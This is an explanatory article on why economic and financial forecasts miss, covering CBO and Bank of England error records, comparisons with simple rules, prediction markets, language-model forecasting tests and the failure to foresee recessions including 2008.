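# Why economic and financial forecasts are unreliable, and what economists can usefully tell governments

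## What kinds of prediction do economists make, and how are they judged?

Economic forecasters estimate the future values of quantities such as national output, prices, unemployment and government borrowing. Governments use the forecasts to plan taxes and spending a year or more ahead. Central banks use them because changes in interest rates take time to affect prices, and firms and investors buy them to guide their own plans. Forecasting has a poor reputation, and some errors have been very large. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) records that British inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecast.

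But economists make other predictions besides inflation forecasts, and a miss does not mean the same thing for all of them.

### Five kinds of statement

The simplest kind of prediction is the point forecast, a single number for a future quantity. For example, in January 2026 the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecast that real GDP (national output adjusted for price changes) would grow by 2.2 percent that year (CBO 2026). The CBO supplies Congress with budget estimates and makes no policy recommendations.

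A conditional projection gives what the forecaster expects to happen if stated assumptions hold. By law, CBO must assume that current laws will generally stay as they are and that any change already written into them will happen on schedule. Aaron Betz of CBO gives an example in his slides, *CBO's Economic Forecast* (2025). American taxpayers could deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes from their taxable income in 2025, but the limit falls to $10,000 after 2029. CBO builds the fall into its figures whether or not anyone believes Congress will let it happen. In February 2026, CBO projected a federal deficit of $1.9 trillion for the fiscal year on the assumption of current law. A conditional projection under current policy is called a baseline, and it is mainly used as a yardstick for proposed changes. The White House budget office, OMB, describes a baseline in *Current Services Estimates*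 as "not a prediction of the final outcome" of the budget process.

These first two kinds overlap. CBO aims its growth forecast at the middle of the likely outcomes under current law, so the 2.2 percent is also a conditional projection, though the condition is easy to miss. Most official point forecasts also depend on conditions that are easy to miss.

A scenario works out what would happen in one possible future, which need not be the likeliest. After war in the Middle East drove up energy prices in 2026, the Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three. In the mildest, oil and gas prices followed the path traders were already paying for future delivery, and nervous households cut their spending. In the harshest, energy prices rose sharply and stayed high, and firms and workers responded with bigger increases in prices and pay. Inflation went above 6 percent in the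 harshest scenario and only a little over 3.5 percent in the other two. A scenario should be judged by whether its result follows from its assumptions, not by how close it came to what later happened.

A cost estimate is the expected effect of one law or measure on the public budget, compared with the baseline. Americans call it a score and the British call it a policy costing. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. For example, if Congress voted to keep the $40,000 limit on the tax deduction after 2029, taxpayers would notice no change from one year to the next, but CBO would record a cost because its baseline already counts the extra revenue from the lower limit scheduled to follow.

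The last kind is the prediction of an asset price, such as a bank strategist's forecast that a share index will end next year 10 percent higher than today. Official bodies make such predictions too, though less visibly. In January 2026, CBO forecast that the yield on ten-year US government bonds would reach 4.3 percent at the end of 2028. Because a bond's price falls when its yield rises, this is also a forecast of bond prices. Unlike a forecast of unemployment, a forecast of an asset price has to beat the judgement of everyone already trading the asset.

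Many organisations publish these statements. Central banks forecast inflation and growth, and the Bank of England does so four times a year. The International Monetary Fund covers most of the world's economies in its *World Economic Outlook*. CBO's British counterpart is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Its October 2026 forecast, as cited in the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), had government borrowing falling from 4.2 percent of GDP in 2026–27 to 1.8 percent in 2031–32. Banks and consultancies also produce forecasts, and several surveys average them. The best known in the United States is the Blue Chip consensus, which combines about 50 private forecasts. The *Wall Street Journal* and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia run others.

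### How an official forecast is made

The Bank of England says its staff begin a forecast by settling what they will take as given. They use financial markets to infer the future paths of Bank Rate (the Bank's policy interest rate), foreign interest rates, and commodity and wholesale energy prices. For taxes and public spending, they use the government's announced plans, as the OBR has projected them.

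They then estimate the current state of the economy, because official figures for the quarter just ended are incomplete when the forecast appears and figures for the current quarter barely exist. For those two quarters, staff rely on statistical models that extrapolate recent patterns and draw on monthly data and business surveys, without any theory of why the numbers move. Inflation data arrive sooner, so staff use them in these models to cover one more quarter. Over such short periods, these models tend to be more accurate than models built on economic theory.

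Forecasts from the next quarter to three years ahead use a structural model. The Bank's, called COMPASS, is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a system of equations for how households, firms and policymakers behave and affect one another when random shocks hit. Its main mechanism is roughly that when output grows faster than the economy's capacity, unemployment falls, scarcer workers win higher pay, and firms pass the cost on in prices. Higher interest rates have the opposite effect. More specialised models fill in what COMPASS leaves out, including the unemployment rate. CBO's method differs in detail. It first projects the output the economy could sustain, based on the labour force, the stock of capital and productivity, and then uses a separate model for how actual output moves around that level.

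Forecasters apply judgement last, and it can change the forecast a good deal. In November 2026 the Bank had little evidence that higher energy prices were feeding into wages and other prices. Its staff and its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, nevertheless judged that this would happen, which added on average a little over half a percentage point to projected inflation in the second half of the forecast period. A majority of the Committee accepts the published projection as a reasonable baseline. Until recently the Bank described it more strongly, as the Committee's "best collective judgement".

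The Bank takes the interest-rate path in its forecast from the markets, so the Committee's own decisions can contribute to the forecast's "error". Traders expected Bank Rate to rise from 4 percent to about 4.9 percent by the end of 2027, and on that path the Bank projected inflation of 1.8 percent at the end of 2029, slightly under its 2 percent target. If the Committee chooses to raise rates by less, inflation will probably end up higher than projected. The Bank accepts this, and says that its conditional forecasts are "not designed to maximise forecast accuracy".

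### Measuring the miss

The outturn is the figure that statisticians later record for a quantity. The forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn, so a positive error is an overestimate. CBO (2023) uses this convention in reviewing its own forecasting record. The Bank of England subtracts the forecast from the outturn, so comparing the two bodies' tables requires reversing one set of signs.

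Suppose a forecaster predicts growth of 2 percent a year for three years, but the economy grows by 3 percent in the first year and 1.5 percent in the second, then shrinks by 1 percent in the third.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Outturn | 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Error | −1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Size of error | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Error squared | 1 | 0.25 | 9 |

The average error is (−1 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 3, or 0.83 percentage points. This measures bias, the tendency to miss in one direction, and shows that the forecaster was too optimistic on average. It is a poor guide to accuracy because misses in opposite directions cancel. A forecaster who was 5 points too high one year and 5 points too low the next would have an average error of zero. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction, which gives (1 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 3 = 1.5. The root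 mean square error squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives √((1 + 0.25 + 9) ÷ 3) = 1.85. It is larger because squaring gives big misses extra weight, and the third year alone accounts for 9 of the 10.25 total.

The mean squared error, 3.42, equals the squared bias (0.69) plus the variance of the errors around that bias (2.72). Even if the forecaster had known to subtract 0.83 from every forecast, the root mean square error would still have been 1.65. Most of the mean squared error came from the variance, which is much harder to reduce than a constant bias.

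Past errors also give a rough idea of how far to trust the next forecast. If errors are centred on zero and follow something like a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes will fall within one root mean square error of the forecast. In February 2023 CBO expected growth to average 1.9 percent over five years and, based on its past errors, estimated a two-thirds chance that the average would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. The Bank uses a fan chart, which shows a forecast as widening bands of probability. It sets the width of the fan from its errors since 2004 so that outcomes should fall inside it 90 times in 100, but it leaves out the pandemic, which makes the fan narrower.

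A forecast's measured error can depend on which published figure it is compared with and whether the error is calculated for a single year or a longer period. British statisticians do not revise consumer price inflation, but they revise GDP for years. The Bank of England's current-year growth forecasts since August 2021 have a root mean square error of 0.5 percentage points against the first published figures and 1.4 against the later ones. CBO averages growth over two years before calculating the error. Its January 2017 forecast was 0.1 points too high for 2017 and 0.9 too low for 2018, which it records as a single error of −0.4.

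### Why a forecast needs a rival

An average error of 1.5 points would be poor for a country whose growth barely varies but respectable for one that swings between boom and slump. Economists therefore usually compare a forecaster's errors with those of other forecasters, or of a very simple rule, over the same years, since all of them faced the same shocks.

The simplest rule is the no-change forecast, which sets next year's figure equal to the latest one. Suppose growth in the year before our example was 2 percent. The rule then predicts 2, 3 and 1.5 percent, and its errors are −1, 1.5 and 2.5. Its mean absolute error is 1.67, worse than the forecaster's 1.5, but its root mean square error is 1.78, slightly better than the forecaster's 1.85, because its forecast for the slump year already reflected the slowdown and so missed by less. A government that could tolerate several small errors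 but not one large one should give more weight to the root mean square error. In practice, three years would be far too few to show which forecast is more accurate, and CBO runs statistical tests on such differences.

The Bank of England compares its forecasts with those of an equation that predicts each variable from its own past, a larger statistical model, and the COMPASS model run without staff judgement, and with the average of outside forecasts. It divides each rival's root mean square error by its own, so a ratio above 1 means that the Bank did better. It re-estimates the rival models for each quarter using only the data that existed at the time, so that they don't benefit from hindsight. This is an out-of-sample test, which means that the models are tested on data that wasn't used to build them.

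Other forecasters are a harder benchmark to beat than a mechanical rule, and their average is harder still, because individuals rarely beat it for long. The average also helps expose wishful forecasts. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, head of the White House's National Economic Council, forecast growth of 5 percent in 2027. *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Menzie Chinn, 2026) plotted that figure and the administration's budget forecast beside two surveys of forecasters. By August reported GDP was tracking the average from the *Wall Street Journal*'s April survey. Hassett's forecast can't be checked until growth figures for 2027 are available.

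### When the assumption fails

A conditional projection can turn out wrong simply because the condition it assumed did not hold. The forecaster is at fault only if they misjudged how the economy or the budget works.

CBO's projection of the 2026 US deficit shows how a forecast can miss because a policy it assumed has changed. In February, CBO projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion, based on trade policy as it stood on 20 November 2025. On 20 February the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) soon reported that customs receipts had fallen short, and by August CBO expected a deficit of $2.1 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), tariff income was heading for $250 billion less than CBO had projected, while spending was running close to the baseline. Higher revenue from income and payroll taxes made up part of the loss, according to *12-Month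 Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog. Because the February projection assumed the tariffs would stay, most of the miss is not evidence of how well CBO estimates customs revenue.

The same problem distorts comparisons between forecasters. In early 2009 private forecasters raised their growth forecasts because they expected Congress to pass a stimulus package. CBO could not, because its forecasts must assume current law, and the package became law shortly after its forecast came out. CBO thinks much the same probably happened before the 2017 tax cut and the 2021 pandemic relief act. Part of any gap between CBO's forecasts and the Blue Chip average in those years is due to this rule.

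Blaming a failed assumption is also a convenient excuse, so the claim needs checking. One way is to put the true values into the model afterwards and see how much of the error disappears. The Bank did this for its August 2021 inflation forecast, which had assumed a gas price 77 percent below the actual price a year later. Using actual energy prices removed about 4 points of the 8.2-point peak error, and the Bank attributes most of the rest to other global shocks. The test is a little generous to the 2021 model, because staff ran it on a version of COMPASS with a treatment of energy that they had improved after the event. The 2021 model might not have done as well even with the correct gas prices.

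Some forecasts depend on conditions that are doubtful from the start. CBO's baseline assumes that temporary tax cuts will expire on schedule, although Congress often extends them. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* therefore compares a projection based on the official assumptions with a "current-policy" projection based on more realistic ones. Federal debt held by the public reaches 175 percent of GDP by 2056 under the official assumptions and a higher level under current policy. Congress needs the official projection to score bills, but the current-policy projection is a better guide to how much the government is likely to owe.

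## How accurate are forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment?

CBO has published an economic forecast every winter since 1976. In its 2023 review, CBO compared these forecasts with what happened, and with the forecasts of the White House and the Blue Chip consensus for the years in which all three exist. The table shows root mean square errors in percentage points. As in the 2017 example above, CBO averages each quantity over the first two or five years of the forecast before calculating the error.

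| | CBO, 2 years | White House, 2 years | Blue Chip, 2 years | CBO, 5 years | White House, 5 years | Blue Chip, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output growth | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Three-month interest rate | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
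| Ten-year interest rate | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The growth errors are large for an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3 percent a year. CBO's 2023 forecast was for growth of 1.9 percent a year over five years, with a range of 0.6 to 3.1 percent based on a similar error of 1.2 points. After five years, the economy would be 3 percent larger at the bottom of that range and about 16 percent larger at the top. Tax revenue follows national income fairly closely, so the government's budget would be very different in the two cases.

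CBO's forecasts of growth and inflation are more accurate over five years than over two because they are forecasts of averages. A burst of inflation and the lower inflation that follows partly offset each other in a five-year average, while a two-year average may include only the burst. The smaller five-year errors don't mean that CBO knows more about the fifth year than about next year.

Interest rates are different, because they drifted down for decades and forecasters kept expecting the decline to stop. CBO's five-year forecasts of the three-month rate were 1.2 points too high on average, Blue Chip's 1.3 and the White House's 0.8. CBO's bias, squared, is 1.44, more than half of its mean squared error of 2.56. Interest rate forecasts that are too high also make projected deficits and debt too high. A forecaster who had subtracted a point from each year's forecast would have done better,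 but would have had to guess that the decline would continue.

An average error near zero can also hide long runs of errors in one direction. CBO's two-year growth forecasts have almost no bias over the whole period, but they tended to be too low in the 1980s and 1990s and too high after 2000. The Federal Reserve made the same mistakes in the same decades. The White House was more consistently optimistic. Its growth forecasts were on average 0.3 points too high over two years and 0.5 over five, partly because it assumes Congress will adopt the president's budget.

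### The Bank of England since 2015

The Bank of England's January 2026 evaluation covers a shorter and more turbulent period. Staff examined forecasts of inflation, GDP growth, wage growth and unemployment made from February 2015 to August 2025, for horizons from the current quarter to three years ahead. They compared the forecasts with official figures as they stood three years later, where these existed.

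Forecasts became much less accurate after the pandemic. The root mean square error of inflation forecasts one year ahead was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. The error for wage growth rose from 0.9 to 3.1 and that for GDP growth from 0.5 to 1.5. The error for unemployment hardly changed, rising from 0.6 to 0.7.

The errors of the rival methods grew as well, and the Bank concludes that none of them would have outperformed its own forecasts over the decade. This is mostly true, but COMPASS, run without staff judgement, was about a tenth more accurate than the published forecasts of inflation two and three years ahead. However, staff tested the 2025 version of COMPASS, which included improvements they made to its treatment of energy after the energy shock. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, they also gave COMPASS and the larger statistical model their own short-term forecasts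 and the Bank's assumptions about interest rates and energy prices. Close results against these two rivals are therefore weaker evidence about purely mechanical forecasting than they seem.

The weakest results are for the labour market. A simple equation that used only past unemployment had an error about a fifth smaller than the Bank's one year ahead, and about 70 percent smaller for the current quarter. This is partly because the Bank assumed that the government's pandemic job-support scheme would end on the announced date, and the government kept moving the date. Errors were relatively large in other years too. In 2015–19 the Bank's forecasts of unemployment three years ahead were 1.0 point too high on average, and their root mean square error was 1.1, so almost all of the error came from consistently forecasting too much unemployment.

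Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning from forecast errors* that the Bank's own evaluation office had already found bias in the wage and unemployment forecasts up to 2014. Such bias is hard to correct because it can change direction. Before the pandemic the Bank overestimated wage growth by an average of 0.9 percentage points three years ahead, but since mid-2021 it has underestimated it by nearly 3 points two years ahead. Lowering the wage forecast to correct for the errors of the 2010s would have made the later errors worse.

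The Bank also tested whether its forecasts made full use of the available information. If they did, past revisions to a forecast should not help to predict the next one. If a forecaster who has just raised a forecast usually raises it again three months later, the first revision was too small. The GDP and unemployment forecasts failed this test. Inflation forecasts narrowly passed it and did well on most of the related tests. Wage forecasts passed the revision test but failed another, which checks whether adding a constant or rescaling would have improved them.

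### The inflation of 2021–23

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0 percent at the end of that year and fall gradually to about 2 percent by the end of 2023. Instead it peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022 and returned close to the forecast path only in mid-2024. The largest error for a single quarter was 8.2 percentage points, at the end of 2022.

About 4 of those points came from energy, as the Bank's rerun with actual energy prices showed, after wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600 percent over 2021 and 2022. The prices of other imported goods also rose faster than the Bank expected, as supply chains struggled to meet demand after the lockdowns. Under the Bank's usual assumptions about how import prices affect shop prices, this explains nearly 1 point more. Staff estimate that a further 2 points arose because firms passed the costs on unusually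 quickly and fully. They based that last estimate on a later analysis of which goods had become more expensive. The explanation is plausible, but nobody had included it in a model in 2021.

Interest rates, by contrast, made the forecast error smaller. In August 2021 the Bank assumed, in line with financial markets, that Bank Rate would rise by 0.45 percentage points. The Monetary Policy Committee eventually raised it by 5.15 points, which kept inflation lower than it would have been on the assumed path.

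The failure to forecast how slowly inflation would fall after its peak is more troubling than the failure to forecast the peak itself. Forecasts made from August 2021 onwards for inflation two years ahead were nearly 2 percentage points too low on average. Energy can't explain this, because wholesale energy prices later fell further than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts between November 2021 and August 2022. That should have left inflation below those forecasts, but it was above them.

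Nobody could reasonably expect the Bank to foresee a war, but by mid-2022 the shock was clear, and the Bank had to work out how higher energy and import prices would feed into wages and then into other prices. Economists build structural models for this purpose. The Bank thinks much of the problem came from second-round effects: people came to expect higher inflation and won bigger pay rises, and firms raised prices to cover the cost. By one model's estimate, these effects added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Committee had added its own allowance for them to the models' output, which reduced the errors on average but was too small. Separate research by Bank staff on forecasts from 2011 to 2024 suggests that the Bank had underestimated how strongly wages feed into prices two to three years later, although such results can easily change with the years chosen.

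Firms and workers may instead have permanently changed how they set prices and pay. There is too little data so far to distinguish this from a slow second-round effect. Since August 2021, the Bank has 13 errors for forecasts one year ahead and only five for forecasts three years ahead, all from one episode.

The Bank also made a large error of the opposite kind. In August 2022 it assumed that gas prices would stay near their peak, and it forecast a prolonged fall in GDP. Gas prices fell, the government capped household energy bills, and the long downturn did not happen. Bank staff now also think that higher energy prices reduce economic activity by less than their earlier models implied.

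### Why forecasters do about equally well

The forecasters in the American table are about equally accurate. CBO ran statistical tests on 16 pairs of its own and Blue Chip errors, and was significantly more accurate in one pair and significantly less accurate in another. The White House was never significantly more accurate than CBO and was significantly less accurate in 4 of 20 comparisons. In its July 2025 update, CBO also compared its forecasts with the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters.

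In Britain, the average of outside forecasts had errors 1 to 1.2 times as large as the Bank of England's, depending on the quantity and the horizon. Evaluations in New Zealand and Sweden, which Abiry and colleagues review, also found that the central bank was about as accurate as large private forecasters, or somewhat more accurate, through the pandemic and the years just after.

When forecasters perform this similarly, most of each one's error must come from something they share. It may be news that arrives after all of them have published, or a common mistake, since they use the same data and similar theories and read one another's forecasts. The inflation of 2022 looks mainly like news, because mechanical rules that ignore opinion missed it too. In 2022–25, one-year-ahead forecasts from the equation based only on past inflation were 3.3 points too low on average, while the Bank's were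 1.9 points too low. The interest rate errors look more like a common mistake, repeated for decades.

A forecast may be at least as accurate as others and still leave room for improvement. Abiry and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jennifer Castle and co-authors, who adjusted the next forecast whenever recent errors had run in the same direction. Applied to inflation after the pandemic, this method could have beaten the Bank's forecasts. However, the researchers chose a period when the trend had clearly shifted, and a method that reacts quickly to every run of errors will sometimes react to chance.

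A government will gain little accuracy by changing forecaster, because forecasters make similar errors. Knowing how large those errors usually are is more useful.

### What a forecast adds to a simple rule

The clearest evidence comes from the Bank of England's comparison of its forecasts with those of an equation that uses only a quantity's own past values and in effect expects the quantity to drift back towards its long-run average. The table gives the equation's root mean square error over 2015–25 divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank's forecasts were more accurate.

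| | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's errors in forecasting inflation and growth for the current quarter are less than a third the size of the equation's. Staff have monthly figures and business surveys, and during the pandemic they could judge what a lockdown would do to output while the equation was still extrapolating from normal times. Much of the Bank's advantage on GDP comes from the pandemic quarters. Its errors are still a fifth to a third smaller one year ahead, but it has no advantage two or three years ahead.

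Two or three years after a forecast, any unusual conditions on the day it was made have mostly faded. The economy is then near its average, or a shock that nobody foresaw has pushed it away. Expert knowledge of conditions at the time of the forecast doesn't help much in either case. The Bank's inflation forecasts for two and three years ahead had errors of 0.6 and 0.5 points in 2015–19, before the pandemic and the energy shock, and 4.9 and 4.8 points in 2022–25.

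The results for the labour market are again different. The Bank's wage forecasts were no better than the equation's at any horizon. Its unemployment forecasts were worse than the equation's up to a year ahead but better after that, despite their persistent upward bias.

Comparison with the even cruder no-change rule also suggests modest skill. Abiry and colleagues report that two Bank researchers compared the Bank's forecasts up to 2024 with that rule and with a simple equation, and that the forecasts were relatively accurate against both.

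*LGB+* (2026) compares classical models, machine-learning methods and the Survey of Professional Forecasters on quarterly American data, including the years after the pandemic. The human forecasters had an edge over purely statistical methods when policy shifts caused abrupt changes. They could read an announcement and work out that next year would not resemble the last ten, which a model trained on those ten years cannot easily do.

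The Bank's forecasts two or three years ahead also have a use besides accurate prediction, because they show what should happen to inflation if interest rates follow a stated path. An equation that contains only past inflation can't show this, however small its errors.

### Prediction markets and language models

Prediction markets now do about as well as professional economists at forecasting figures due within weeks. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if, for example, next month's inflation figure exceeds a given threshold, and the price of each contract gives a rough probability. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared these prices with surveys and with forecasts derived from other financial markets, and judged the prices a valuable benchmark. According to Axios's report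 on the paper, *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026), Kalshi may outperform both the surveys and the other markets on some key data. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) is more restrained, finding Kalshi's average inflation forecast broadly in line with the Reuters poll of economists. Kalshi also provides a running measure of risk. After surprising inflation news, the spread of probabilities changes even when the central forecast doesn't move away from the economists'.

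Language models are harder to test on past data than conventional equations because of look-ahead bias. An economist can estimate an equation using only the figures available at the time, but a language model's training text already includes the later ones. If a researcher uses a model in 2026 to forecast British inflation as of August 2021, that text includes both the outturn and years of commentary on the forecasting error, and an instruction to ignore later events does not remove this information. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked how models' forecasts of past data respond to changes in the prompt, and none of the models passed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, estimated how likely a model was to have absorbed the outcome for a given company on a given date. The estimate was clearly positive for dates within the training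 period and fell to almost zero right after it ended. The model appeared best at predicting share returns where the estimate was high.

Data revisions cause a second leak, because a model trained on today's corrected GDP figures uses information that nobody had at the time. *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for economic data, avoided both leaks by training first on artificial data and then only on figures as they stood at each past date.

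The cleanest way to test a language model's forecasts is to collect them before the official figures are known. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four models with web search estimate sixteen American indicators every hour in the weeks before each official release. Their scoring gave more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. Over six months the best model, GPT-5, tied with the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists, though results varied widely between indicators. The researchers looked for signs that the models had copied the published forecasts and found none. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the test covered months that were ending or already over, so it rewarded gathering information quickly. It gives no evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead, where the Bank's own advantage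 over a simple equation disappears.

Models have improved quickly on more general questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best automated ones, on questions not confined to economics. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual automated forecaster.

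## Why do forecasters miss recessions?

Growth forecasts are least accurate in recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 with what happened. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, and found 153 in 1,306 country-years, or 12 percent. The private forecasts came from Consensus Forecasts, a survey that averages the predictions of prominent analysts in each country, and the official ones came from the IMF. The table shows how the average private forecast changed as a recession approached.

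| Forecast made in | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (in 1,153 other years) | Share of recession calls that were right | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points |

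In the spring of the year before each recession, forecasters predicted only 5 of the 153. They predicted none of the 70 recessions that occurred before 2008.

Forecasters noticed trouble, but late. In January of the year before a recession, their average growth forecast was almost the same as for any other year, about 3 percent in advanced economies and 4.5 percent in emerging ones. They began cutting it around the middle of that year and continued a little at a time until the following December. The consensus forecast for American growth in 2009 was about 3 percent in January 2008 and ended close to the actual result, a fall of 2.8 percent.

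The IMF did no better. It missed 147 recessions in its forecasts from the spring of the year before the recession, and 40 in its forecasts from October of the recession year. Its errors had a correlation above 0.9 with those of the private forecasters.

Forecasters missed strong booms too. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which a country's growth was more than one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation) above its average. Even in December of a boom year, forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Forecasters therefore stay too close to normal growth in both directions, rather than simply being too optimistic.

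### What an average hides

Forecasters miss recessions partly because a forecast that averages the possible outcomes can show growth even when there is a substantial risk of recession. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance that output will fall by 2 percent and an 80 percent chance that it will grow by 2.5 percent. The average is 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2.5 = 1.6, so a forecaster who wants to be right on average will publish growth of 1.6 percent. With these two outcomes, the chance of a recession would have to pass about 56 percent before the average fell below zero.

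Forecasting the recession, at −2, would give an expected root mean square error of 4.0 points, compared with 1.8 for the forecast of 1.6. If clients judge by mean absolute error, the best forecast is 2.5, which makes no allowance for a recession.

The Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) asked its panel to forecast growth and to estimate the chance that output would fall. On average, the panel put that chance at between 43 and 50 percent for each quarter of 2023. Yet the median growth forecast was positive in all four quarters. Someone who read only the growth forecasts would not have known how likely the panel thought a fall in output was.

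The arithmetic explains why forecasts rarely go below zero, but not why they look the same before a recession as before any other year. If the forecaster in the example had put the chance of a recession at 12 percent in most years and 40 percent before an actual recession, the published forecasts would have been about 2.0 and 0.7 percent. An and colleagues found almost no such gap in forecasts made in the spring of the year before. That far ahead, forecasters had very little information that distinguished recession years from others.

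### How often a warning is right

Even a good warning system would often be wrong, because recessions are uncommon. Suppose that recessions begin in 12 percent of years, and that a system catches 60 percent of them but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 100 years, it would on average catch 7.2 of the 12 recessions and raise 8.8 false alarms in the other 88 years. So 7.2 of its 16 warnings, or 45 percent, would be right.

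Such a warning is still useful. It raises the estimated chance of a recession from 12 percent to 45 percent, and in years with no warning the chance drops to about 6 percent. False alarms make the warnings less reliable than missed recessions do. If the method caught every recession but gave just as many false alarms, 58 percent of its warnings would be right. If it gave half as many false alarms but still missed four recessions in ten, 62 percent would be right.

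Consensus forecasters are extremely cautious about predicting recessions. In the spring of the previous year, they predicted 3 percent of recessions and raised false alarms in less than 1 percent of years without one. Even so, most of their few warnings were wrong.

### Slow revisions, herding and reputation

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus argued that forecasters are slow to adjust their forecasts to bad news. The forecasts in An and colleagues' data fail his revision test, as the Bank of England's growth forecasts did. When private forecasters cut a growth forecast by 1 percentage point between October and April, they typically cut it by another 0.35 points by the following October. After a cut of the same size, the IMF typically cut its forecast by another 0.21 points.

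This is good evidence that forecasters are slow in general, but weaker evidence that they are slow in recessions. An and colleagues found no statistically significant pattern of this kind in recession years, when forecasters cut their forecasts by about 1.6 points more than usual between April and October. Their estimates for those years are imprecise, though, so forecasters may still be somewhat slow then. Forecasters do update their forecasts in recession years, but by too little. Ahir and Loungani (2014) report that the consensus changes every month in those years and that individual forecasters revise often as well.

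There is also some evidence of herding. Loungani and Trehan (2002), in *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, describe a study by Giampiero Gallo, Clive Granger and Yongil Jeon of forecasts for three countries, including the United States. The previous month's consensus strongly influenced each forecaster's next forecast, which could draw the whole group towards a number far from the actual outcome. Following the consensus can be sensible because it contains other people's information, but if everyone does so, the average contains fewer independent opinions than there are forecasters.

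The third suggestion is that a false alarm hurts a forecaster more than a miss. Someone who misses a recession along with everyone else loses little, while someone who alone predicts a recession that never comes may lose clients. Gary Shilling, a private forecaster whom Loungani and Trehan quote, said that "Most economists are paid to be cheerleaders." The consensus gave few false alarms, as this theory predicts, but honest forecasters who published averages would also have given few. The IMF also misses as many recessions even though it has no clients to lose, and forecasters who were paid to be cheerful should not have underestimated booms.

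Forecasters predict recoveries more accurately than recessions. In 26 industrial countries, forecasts made at the start of a recovery year were wrong by about 0.3 points on average, compared with almost 2 points at the start of a recession year. Recessions in rich countries usually last less than a year, so a forecast of a return to normal is usually right. It fails when a recession lasts longer, as in Britain, where forecasters throughout 1991 expected normal growth in 1992 and the recession continued. This looks more like a lack of information about when the economy will leave its normal path than a reluctance to give bad news, though the explanations can all be partly true.

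### The crisis of 2008

The American recession that led into the financial crisis began in December 2007. *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* (Loungani and Tamirisa, 2009) traced the forecasts of growth for 2008. In January 2007 the consensus was around 3 percent. In September 2008, nine months into the recession, it was still about 1¾ percent, and forecasters cut it sharply only in the last quarter. Output fell by 0.3 percent in 2008, according to the figures An and colleagues use.

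Officials made the same mistake. Ahir and Loungani recall that in March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said the damage from risky "subprime" mortgages seemed likely to be contained. By September of the preceding year, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions worldwide in 2008–09. Recessions that follow a banking crisis seem especially hard to forecast. In advanced economies, Loungani and Tamirisa found forecast errors of 3.0 points in these recessions, compared with 1.3 in recessions generally, though their sample had only five banking crises.

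Some economists did give warnings before the 2008 financial crisis. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the IMF, told a conference of central bankers that modern finance rewarded managers for taking hidden risks, and that lending between banks could freeze in a crisis. The same year Robert Shiller wrote that falling house prices could bankrupt households and then financial institutions, and perhaps cause a worldwide recession. Neither said when this might happen. Nouriel Roubini was more specific. In September 2006 he told an audience at the IMF that the United States was likely to face a housing bust, an oil shock and a deep recession, with mortgage losses spreading through the global financial system.

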